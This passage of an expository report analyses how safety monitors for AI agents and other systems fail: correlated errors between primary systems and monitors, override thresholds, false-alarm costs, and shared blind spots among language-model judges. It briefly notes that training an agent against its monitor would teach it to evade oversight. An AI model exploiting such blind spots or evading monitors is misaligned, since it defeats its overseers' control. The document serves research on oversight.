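The first term is the product rule. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so the product rule is right only in that case. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, so the extra 0.01 comes from the changing conditions.

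The effect is much larger for rare failures. In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs. Under the product rule, two programs would fail together on about 4 inputs in 100 million. Because some inputs are harder than others, they fail together on about 6 in a million, roughly 150 times as often. The second program's failure rate is 0.02% overall but 3% on the inputs where the first has failed. To get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, engineers would need 17 programs instead of the 5 they would need if failures were independent.

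Eckhardt and Lee chose these difficulty figures for illustration because almost no data existed. Knight and Leveson soon found in an experiment that separately written programs had strongly dependent failures. Researchers have since found correlated errors among language models.

The formula describes the average over many pairs of programs, and a particular pair may do much better. Two programs whose faults happen to affect different inputs never fail together at all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked whether engineers could bring this about on purpose. They let the two versions come from different development methods, so each has its own difficulty function. The probability that both fail becomes

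$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs, but it can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of all road hazards occur in fog and half among metal objects whose reflections confuse radar. A camera misses 1.9% of the hazards in fog and 0.1% of those near metal. The radar's figures are reversed, so each sensor misses 1% overall. Two independent sensors with this miss rate would both miss 10 hazards in 100,000. Two separately built camera systems would both miss about 18, while a camera and a radar would both miss only about 2. Every sensor in these pairs has the same overall miss rate, so testing the sensors one at a time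 would not reveal the difference between the pairs.

Negative covariance is hard to achieve in practice. However, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the Eckhardt-Lee result is the worst case, so engineers lose nothing by trying different methods even when the covariance is positive.

Some designers of self-driving cars follow this advice. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) backs up AI perception with conventional, deterministic algorithms. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, argue that duplicating the main driving system does not make it easier to show that a car is safe, partly because common causes of failure are difficult to deal with. They prefer a simpler supervisor built on physical models.

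But different algorithms can still share an error. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes that a separate safety model of the surroundings catches errors in the main model only if it does not contain the same errors at the same time. It also warns that a team may develop the two models so closely together that they are no longer separate. For instance, using a different algorithm does not help if one team builds both systems on the false assumption that pedestrians never appear on motorways.

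### A monitor that might be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identified one special case in which the product rule does hold. The idea came out of safety assessments for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, and it was only required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

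Littlewood and Rushby call such a backup "possibly perfect". In *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation. A failure here means breaking a critical safety claim, such as "the reactor shuts down when it overheats". Departures from the detailed specification don't count, since the specification may itself be wrong.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the main system fails on a given demand and $p_B$ the probability that the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, it rescues every failure of the main system. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, namely that it fails whenever the main system does. The whole then fails with probability at most

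$$P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup is imperfect depends on its design and does not change from one demand to the next. The main system's failure suggests that the demand was difficult, but a difficult demand does not put a fault into the backup. If both systems were merely reliable, multiplying their failure probabilities would be wrong, because a difficult demand makes both more likely to fail.

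The assessors' beliefs about the two systems can still be dependent. If they see the main system fail in a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and should then trust the backup less too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate term $C$, the probability of a fault that defeats both systems. The risk is then at most about $C + P_A \times P_B$, where the capitals mark the assessors' estimates.

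They suggest 1 in 100,000 for $C$, 1 in 1,000 for $P_A$ and 1 in 100 for $P_B$, which gives a risk of 2 in 100,000. Half of that is $C$, so even a backup that was certain to be perfect could only halve the risk. They also report a second method that multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for $p_B$, can be 85% sure that the whole system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

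### Unneeded interventions

Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to a monitor that watches one operating system and raises an alarm when it breaks a safety rule. For misses, the failure rate is at most

$$M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}$$

where $M_1$ covers parts that the monitor shares with the primary system, such as sensors, $F_A$ is the primary system's failure rate, and $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause misses. For false interventions, the rate is at most

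$$M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2}$$

where $M_2$ again covers shared parts, $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false interventions, and $F_{B2}$ is how often it would intervene wrongly if it had one. The total risk is the sum of the two rates, each multiplied by the cost of that kind of failure.

A miss does harm only when the primary system has also failed, so a small $F_A$ keeps the first product small, but a false intervention can happen at any time. A 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection is therefore good enough for misses. If a false intervention could be disastrous, Littlewood and Rushby think the chance that the monitor has a fault that could cause one may have to be as low as 1 in a million. Testing can relax this requirement by showing that the monitor would rarely intervene wrongly even with such a fault.

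In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates implausible, so the monitor treated them as evidence of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset, which blanked the main instrument displays. The monitor had followed its rule exactly, but the roll rates were real, and the rule was an unreliable test for a faulty connection.

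Efforts to avoid false interventions can also create shared failures. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled the fuel pumps could not send them commands. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms. The condition made the monitor useless when a fuel computer had failed but still appeared healthy. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier with little risk of a false alarm.

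### Can a language model be possibly perfect?

This argument is not useful for today's language-model monitors. A single failure in final testing rules out perfection, and learned monitors such as Pandya and colleagues' ReGuard fail often. Once the monitor is known to be imperfect, $P_B$ equals 1 and the bound on the risk is no better than the primary system's failure rate. The monitor may still prevent many harms, but the bound does not account for them.

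A language model that had passed every test so far would not qualify either. Littlewood and Rushby's case for perfection depends on extreme simplicity and exhaustive analysis, and nobody can exhaustively analyse billions of learned parameters. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the requirement to "quasi-perfection", meaning failures so rare that they make no practical difference. That helps with simple devices whose perfection is slightly in doubt, but a monitor that misses even 1 dangerous action in 100 fails far too often to be quasi-perfect.

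The lesson of Flight 903 applies even more strongly to AI agents. A program can perfectly enforce the rule "never delete files outside this folder", but the rule only roughly matches what would harm the user. How well a rule matches the real danger varies from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the match as a matter of reliability, where the idea of perfection doesn't apply. A language model is useful where nobody can write an exact rule and it has to judge the danger directly.

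The argument may still apply to a small, conventional program that runs beside the language model and blocks a short list of disastrous actions. Engineers could prove that the program blocks them. Baheri and Wei's filter for six file operations is close to this. A language model could help write the program, since the proof would expose mistakes in the code, though not a badly chosen rule. Decisions about all other actions would still depend on the language model's judgement.

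### Measuring the conditional miss rate

To make that judgement, developers have to measure how often the monitor misses the primary system's actual errors. Multiplying this conditional miss rate by the primary system's error rate gives the exact probability that both fail, without assuming that their failures are independent.

Measuring a monitor's conditional miss rate takes a lot of data. If the monitor catches every error in a fair sample of 299 real ones, developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A primary system that errs once in 1,000 actions would take about 300,000 actions to make that many errors. Developers can plant errors to save time, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

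Someone must also find the errors without relying on the monitor. If human reviewers or a third model do this but miss the same errors as the monitor, those errors aren't counted and the measured rate is too low.

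## The choice between missed dangers and false interventions

A monitor that overrides actions on weaker evidence misses fewer dangers but stops more safe actions. The best balance depends on how common danger is and how much harm each kind of error does.

### A monitor as a detector with a threshold

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In the example, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. A doctor who treats every eye at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and treat some healthy ones. If the doctor lowers the threshold to 20, they will miss fewer diseased eyes but treat more healthy ones.

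Many monitors work in the same way, with a danger score in place of the pressure. A *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic") plots, for every possible threshold, the share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches against the share of safe actions that it stops. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the monitor stops nothing, and ends at the top right, where it stops everything. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, while better evidence raises the curve itself. Researchers often summarise a monitor by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random dangerous action scores higher than a random safe one. The area is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect monitor.

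*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports results at two alarm thresholds for a monitor that predicts when a coding agent will fail. At the high threshold, the monitor caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms. At the lower one, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were right. The paper suggests using the high threshold to reset the agent automatically and the low one to alert a person. This makes sense because resetting a healthy session throws away work, while a needless alert takes someone only a moment to check. A developer could use both thresholds together.

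### When an override pays

Let $q$ be the probability, given the monitor's evidence, that an action is dangerous. Let $H$ be the harm that an override would prevent if the action is dangerous, and $F$ the cost of the override if the action is safe. Overriding is worth it on average when

$$qH > (1-q)F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

If missing a dangerous action is as bad as blocking a safe one, the monitor should override when the probability of harm is above 50%. If missing the dangerous action is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9%. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, so the monitor can be right to stop an action that is almost certainly safe.

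$H$ counts only harm that the override can still prevent, so it is zero once the last safe moment has passed, however certain the danger. To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, returned language-model agents to the same point in a simulated task several times and compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases, but quitting was best in 48% because the expert could no longer rescue the task. Training the same kind of model to predict the value of a handover instead of the chance of failure cut the losses from wrong choices by about four-fifths.

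The same reasoning gives the best point on the ROC curve. Let $b$ be the base rate, $T$ the share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches and $f$ its false-intervention rate. The average benefit per action is $bTH - (1-b)fF$. Lowering the threshold raises both $T$ and $f$, and it pays until the slope of the curve falls to

$$\frac{dT}{df} = \frac{(1-b)F}{bH}$$

Swets and colleagues explain that the slope of the ROC curve at any threshold also measures evidence. It equals how many times more likely a dangerous action is to produce that score than a safe one. So the rarer the danger and the more harmful a false intervention, the more evidence the monitor should require before it intervenes.

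### Why most overrides can be wrong

A monitor might review a million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. If it catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops 0.5% of the safe ones, it stops 90 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 5,000 of the 999,900 safe ones, so under 2% of its overrides are correct. The monitor is still worth having if the benefit of preventing one harm outweighs the burden of about 56 false stops (5,000 divided by 90).

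With the same monitor, these figures change greatly with the base rate:

| Base rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped | Share of overrides that are right | False stops per harm prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% | 0.55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% | 5.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 556 |

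If developers tested this monitor on equal numbers of dangerous and safe actions, over 99% of its overrides would be correct. Dangerous actions are usually far more common in test sets than in ordinary use, so this figure is a poor guide to how often overrides will be correct for users. Even on test data, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from common agent monitors occurred on safe runs.

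When danger is rare, reducing false interventions helps more than catching the last few dangers. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would lower the break-even point only from 56 false interventions to 50, while cutting the false-intervention rate to 0.05% would lower it to under 6.

A monitor can pass the break-even test and still have the wrong threshold. At a higher threshold, the same monitor might catch 70 dangerous actions and stop only 1,000 safe ones. The lower threshold would then catch 20 more dangerous actions but stop 4,000 more safe ones, or 200 for each extra catch. If preventing one harm is worth 100 false stops, the monitor is worth having at either threshold, but the higher one is better.

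### What a false stop costs

A false stop usually does little harm to a coding agent's work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has to retry once and usually finds another way. False stops would do much more harm if each one ended the session, because even a low rate makes at least one likely over a long task. At a false-intervention rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 checked commands would have an 87% chance of at least one false stop if they occurred independently. In practice, false stops tend to cluster, so they affect fewer sessions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor with a nominal 5% flag rate per call and found flags in 59% of sessions, compared with the roughly 69% expected if flags were independent.

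A retry can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict when an agent was about to fail. The system then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictor was accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.94, but the interruptions lowered one agent's success rate on a set of questions by about 26 percentage points. If interventions rescue a share $r$ of failing runs and ruin a share $d$ of successful ones, they help only when the failure rate exceeds $d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, they rescued 12% of failing runs and ruined 56% of successful ones, so they would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time on these tasks, and in the full test the best method raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

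Robot monitors can also lose more through false stops than they save by catching failures. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated when it is worth stopping a simulated robot arm and restarting its task. Under its cost assumptions, stopping a doomed attempt immediately saved less than a quarter of the cost of a reset, because the failures only wasted time. A false stop cost more than a full reset. To break even, a monitor that caught every failure could therefore stop no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor had a break-even limit of 1.01% but stopped 7.25%. Using a scripted recovery move instead of a reset cut the net losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but it did not clearly make any of the monitors worthwhile for the two stronger robot controllers.

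Unneeded braking in a car usually causes only a jolt, but it can also lead to a rear-end crash. If 1 in 100 unneeded brakings caused a crash as bad as the one the monitor is meant to prevent, and the rest did no harm, the monitor should brake once the probability of a crash without braking passes about 1%. With a lorry close behind, unneeded braking might cause such a crash 1 time in 5, which would raise the threshold to about 17%. A monitor that can detect vehicles behind the car could use a different threshold in each case.

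The harm from a false abort varies even more for weapons. A false abort wastes a missile and a day if the target is a building that can be attacked again tomorrow, but it may lead to the loss of a ship and its crew if the missile is defending the ship against an incoming attack. If this loss were as bad as hitting a hospital, the monitor should abort only when the missile is more likely than not to hit a hospital. People also disagree about how to weigh a crew's lives against patients' lives, and the formula can't be used to calculate a threshold without choosing a weighting.

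### Looking twice

A second look can remove many false stops at the cost of a few more misses. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags a command, a second stage reconsiders the same input with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone stops 8.5% of safe commands and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones, while both stages together stop 0.4% and miss 17%. If 1 in 10,000 of a million checked commands were dangerous, the results would be:

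| | Dangerous commands stopped | Safe commands stopped | False stops per harm prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 93 | 85,000 | 910 |
| Both stages | 83 | 4,000 | 48 |

Adding the second stage misses about ten more dangers but avoids 81,000 false stops. With these figures, the first stage alone would be better only if a missed danger did more harm than about 7,800 false stops. Losing a production database could easily be worse than 7,800 retries, which favors using the first stage alone, but each false stop does more harm as they become more frequent. At the first stage's false-stop rate of 8.5%, false stops alone would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks per session after about 235 safe commands on average, compared with 5,000 at the two-stage rate of 0.4%. The miss rates are also uncertain, because they come from only 52 real cases.

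The first stage needs a low threshold because the second stage never checks the commands it clears. The second stage can be slow, since it runs on only a small share of commands. But both stages use the same input, so they may make the same mistake if that input is missing a fact. In a car, the second check also uses up time before the last safe moment to intervene.

### Keeping risk and cost apart

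The override rule separates the probability of danger from how bad each error would be. A language model that has to consider both at once may mix them up. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues tested this in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) using code review, where a model accepts or rejects a patch (a proposed change to a program). For each of 360 programming issues, they took one patch that had passed automated tests and one that had failed. Four reviewing models, from DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and OpenAI, gave 15,792 responses in total.

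In the main comparison, each reviewer saw the same patch and evidence under two prompts. One prompt set equal penalties for accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one. The other made the penalty for accepting a bad patch ten times as large and stated the matching threshold for rejection, a failure probability of about 9%. The reviewers should have reported the same probability of failure both times, but their answers differed by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. In a smaller controlled test, three of the four reported lower risk on average when the penalty for accepting a bad patch was larger. Some of the difference was noise, since the reviewers also gave different answers when they saw the same prompt twice. The change was clearly larger than this noise for three reviewers, but not for the DeepSeek reviewer.

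When accepting a bad patch was penalized ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, every reviewer did worse than if it had rejected every patch. Rejecting everything incurs a penalty of 1 per issue, for the good patch turned away, while the reviewers' decisions incurred penalties between 1.4 and 3.7. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities from the prompt that weighted both errors equally and applied the 9% threshold in code, which reduced the penalty to between 1.0 and 1.13.

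They also built a pipeline in which the reviewer estimates the risk without seeing any costs, a second model adds its own score, and ordinary code combines the two and applies the threshold. At equal costs, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches, and its errors cost about 0.07 units less per issue than those made with the reviewer's adjusted score alone. At a ten-to-one cost ratio it accepted none, because the scores were never strong enough evidence that a patch had less than a 9% chance of failing. Separating risk from cost therefore prevented bad approvals at that ratio, but did not make the models accurate enough to approve anything. Half the patches were bad by design, so more might pass in ordinary use, where the failure rate could be lower. It is also unclear whether the reviewers reacted to the cost or to the printed threshold, because the prompts changed both together.

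For monitors, this is a reason to ask the model only for a probability and keep the threshold in code, where developers can change it without changing what the score means. They may still have to reset the threshold when the primary system changes. In *CURA* (2026), when a monitor for agents that operate computers was used on a stronger agent without changing the threshold, its false-alarm rate tripled.

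### When people stop listening

If an override takes the form of an alarm or a request for approval, the result also depends on the person who receives it. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models an alarm and its operator as two detectors whose evidence partly overlaps. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm alone the best balance between missed dangers and false alarms. In the model, that threshold is not the best for the alarm and operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to the alarm.

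Safety engineers often set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing dangers, so most alarms are false. People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators may then respond more slowly or less often.

Studies only partly agree on how false alarms affect drivers' responses to warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received only true warnings moved over faster than those who had received at least one false warning, but two false warnings slowed drivers no more than one. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. That paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied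 about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

False alarms can have a benefit. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, distinguish *compliance* (acting when an alarm sounds) from *reliance* (trusting its silence). Student pilots did a steering task while an alert warned of aircraft on a collision course. When the alert gave four false alarms for every miss, instead of one, the pilots complied less but steered better, probably because they could trust the silence and look at the traffic display less. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that some extra false alarms are justified. But over half of the aircraft were real conflicts, so even the more sensitive alert was right about 72% of the time. Their result may not hold for a monitor whose overrides are right less than 2% of the time.

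Approval prompts for coding agents are closer to that extreme. In a study by Anthropic, paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness could explain some of the drop.

### Switching off and extra use

A monitor that overrides actions automatically works without anyone's compliance, but only if users leave it on. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These figures show that many people will give up protection to avoid interruptions, but they don't predict how many would switch off the classifier, which interrupts people far less often than approval prompts do. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same pattern in Codex, where frustrated users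 switch to a mode that removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

The monitor stops fewer dangerous actions if users switch it off or if it covers only some of those actions. In the million-action example, suppose that only 75% of dangerous actions reach the monitor and that users switch it off for a quarter of their work. It then stops about 51 of the 100 dangerous actions ($100 \times 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.75$) instead of 90. If all the safe actions still reach it while it is on, the break-even point rises from 56 false stops to 74. The rise comes entirely from the lower coverage, because switching the monitor off at random removes correct and false overrides in the same proportion. But users might instead switch it off for the tasks where it interrupts most, and these could also be the most dangerous.

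A monitor can also change how much risk people take, which economists and safety researchers call risk compensation. The best-known claim comes from the economist Sam Peltzman in 1975. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that he found seatbelt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which offset part of the belts' benefit. The paper also cites a study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. Researchers have long debated how large these effects are, and an association doesn't show that the safety measure caused the behaviour.

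For AI agents, the extra risk could come from users running more actions or more dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than others, although keener users may have been more likely to adopt it. In the example, 49 dangerous actions still go ahead with the monitor. If users ran 25% more actions, that would rise to about 62. If they also trusted the agent with work that was twice as dangerous per action, it would rise to about 123, more than the 100 without a monitor. The extra work has value too, so an increase in total harm would not by itself show that the monitor was a mistake.

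*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a cheap and reliable way to undo mistakes tempts developers to let their agents make errors and then reverse them. The developer gains speed, while someone else pays for the computing and bears the risk. The paper compares this to moral hazard, where insured people take less care, and proposes counting every reversal against the agent's record. It does not measure the size of the effect.

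Training could also make the agent more dangerous. *CURA* recommends never training an agent against its own monitor, because this would teach the agent to evade it. The paper's catch rates come from an agent that was not trying to get past its monitor.

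## Experiments on whether separately built systems fail together

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether separately built systems fail on the same cases. They have many people, or in later experiments many AI models, do the same task separately, then count how often their failures coincide.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several programmers or teams write the same program separately. A computer then runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers who calculated the reliability of such systems often assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

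Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

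Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000.

If the programs fail independently and program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the probability that none fails on a given case is $P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i)$, and the probability that exactly one fails is

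$$P_1 = \sum_i \frac{P_0\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Two or more therefore fail with probability $P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$. With the observed failure rates, that should have happened on about 127 of the million cases. It happened on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. To check that this was not chance, Knight and Leveson calculated

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}$$

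where $n$ is the number of cases and $K$ the number with more than one failure. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the result was 100.51.

Based on the published counts, when one program's failure is picked at random, the chance that another randomly chosen program failed on the same case is 1.8%. It would have been about 0.05% if failures had been independent. The product rule therefore underestimated joint failures by a factor of about 36, but the second program was still right in 98% of these cases.

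Some pairs were far worse than this average. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Version 20, written in California, was right on more than 99.9% of cases overall but failed on all 323 of those, so it would have been useless as a monitor for version 8. Version 24 failed on 260 cases, but never on one where any of the nine Virginia programs failed.

Some joint failures came from the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is at the vertex. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed these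 faults and concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would probably do little to prevent joint failures.

### The objections, and what voting still achieved

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small to allow much diversity, and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. They also said UCLA's experiments had produced different results.

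Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had tested their programs themselves before the 200 acceptance tests. More testing might not have helped much, since Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to expose the faults behind joint failures. People who write tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

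The reply argues that the short specification favored diversity. It was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the students, whereas the 64-page specification in a later UCLA study prescribed many of the algorithms. That study also counted identical faults instead of joint failures, so it did not test independence.

A fairer objection is that the programs were small, at a few hundred lines each. Knight and Leveson said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications. But a larger experiment led by NASA also found that programs did not fail independently. David Eckhardt and colleagues describe it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions, using a method close to UCLA's, and the team ran them on 921,000 cases.

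Voting still helped in both experiments. According to the reply, the average failure rate in the 1986 experiment fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a vote of three, a 17-fold improvement. In the NASA experiment it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, a 30-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the 1986 improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Voting helped poor programs much less. In an earlier UCLA experiment, single versions failed on 27% of cases and a vote of three still failed on 20%, though those cases may have been chosen for their difficulty.

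Few of these experiments compared voting with other ways to spend the same money, such as testing a single version more thoroughly. High costs long limited N-version programming to a few safety-critical projects. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

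Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text and often have similar designs, so there is reason to expect them to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the company Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

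On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling for company and design.

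These percentages leave out how often the second model is wrong when the first is, so they are not conditional miss rates. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. They might both be wrong on 10 questions or on 80, and in either case give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions. The percentages matter most for a monitor that works out its own answer and objects if the primary system's answer is different, because such a monitor can catch an error even when its own answer is wrong, as long as the two wrong answers differ.

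Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade another's answers. The grading model gave credit for wrong answers it would have chosen itself, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

Flawed test questions can exaggerate how often models fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to about 12,000 questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On one, all 37 models chose the same answer, which was marked wrong. The paper attributes some such agreement to errors in the test.

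Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called *error consistency*. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected from their accuracies if they were independent. Then

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

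A score of zero means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. The score corrects for chance because two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Goel and colleagues modified the formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its first choice.

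"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The result agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, but both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

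More accurate models can fail together less often even when their errors are more correlated. If two models are each wrong half the time and err independently, both are wrong on 25% of questions. If two better models are each wrong 10% of the time, and one is wrong in 40% of the cases where the other is, both are wrong on 4% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for the judged model's accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

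### Models that check their own work

Deciding whether an action may go ahead is more like checking another system's answer than answering the same question independently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of checking across 37 models and nine sets of mathematics, logic and knowledge problems. Models checked their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from models in different families.

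The team measured how much the share of right answers rose after the checker discarded the ones it judged wrong. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and the checker accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers, or 82%, are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker accepts 28 wrong answers instead of 12, the gain is only 6 points.

Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own work and generally largest when they checked the work of models from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, possibly because they had already checked it while solving the problem. Models in the Qwen3 family used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for older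 families.

Part of the difference may arise because a strong model's own mistakes tend to be subtle, while other families' answers include the cruder mistakes of weak models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 catch their own and each other's errors in difficult mathematics. All three caught errors more easily when they came from Claude, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 was worse at catching Gemini's errors than its own.

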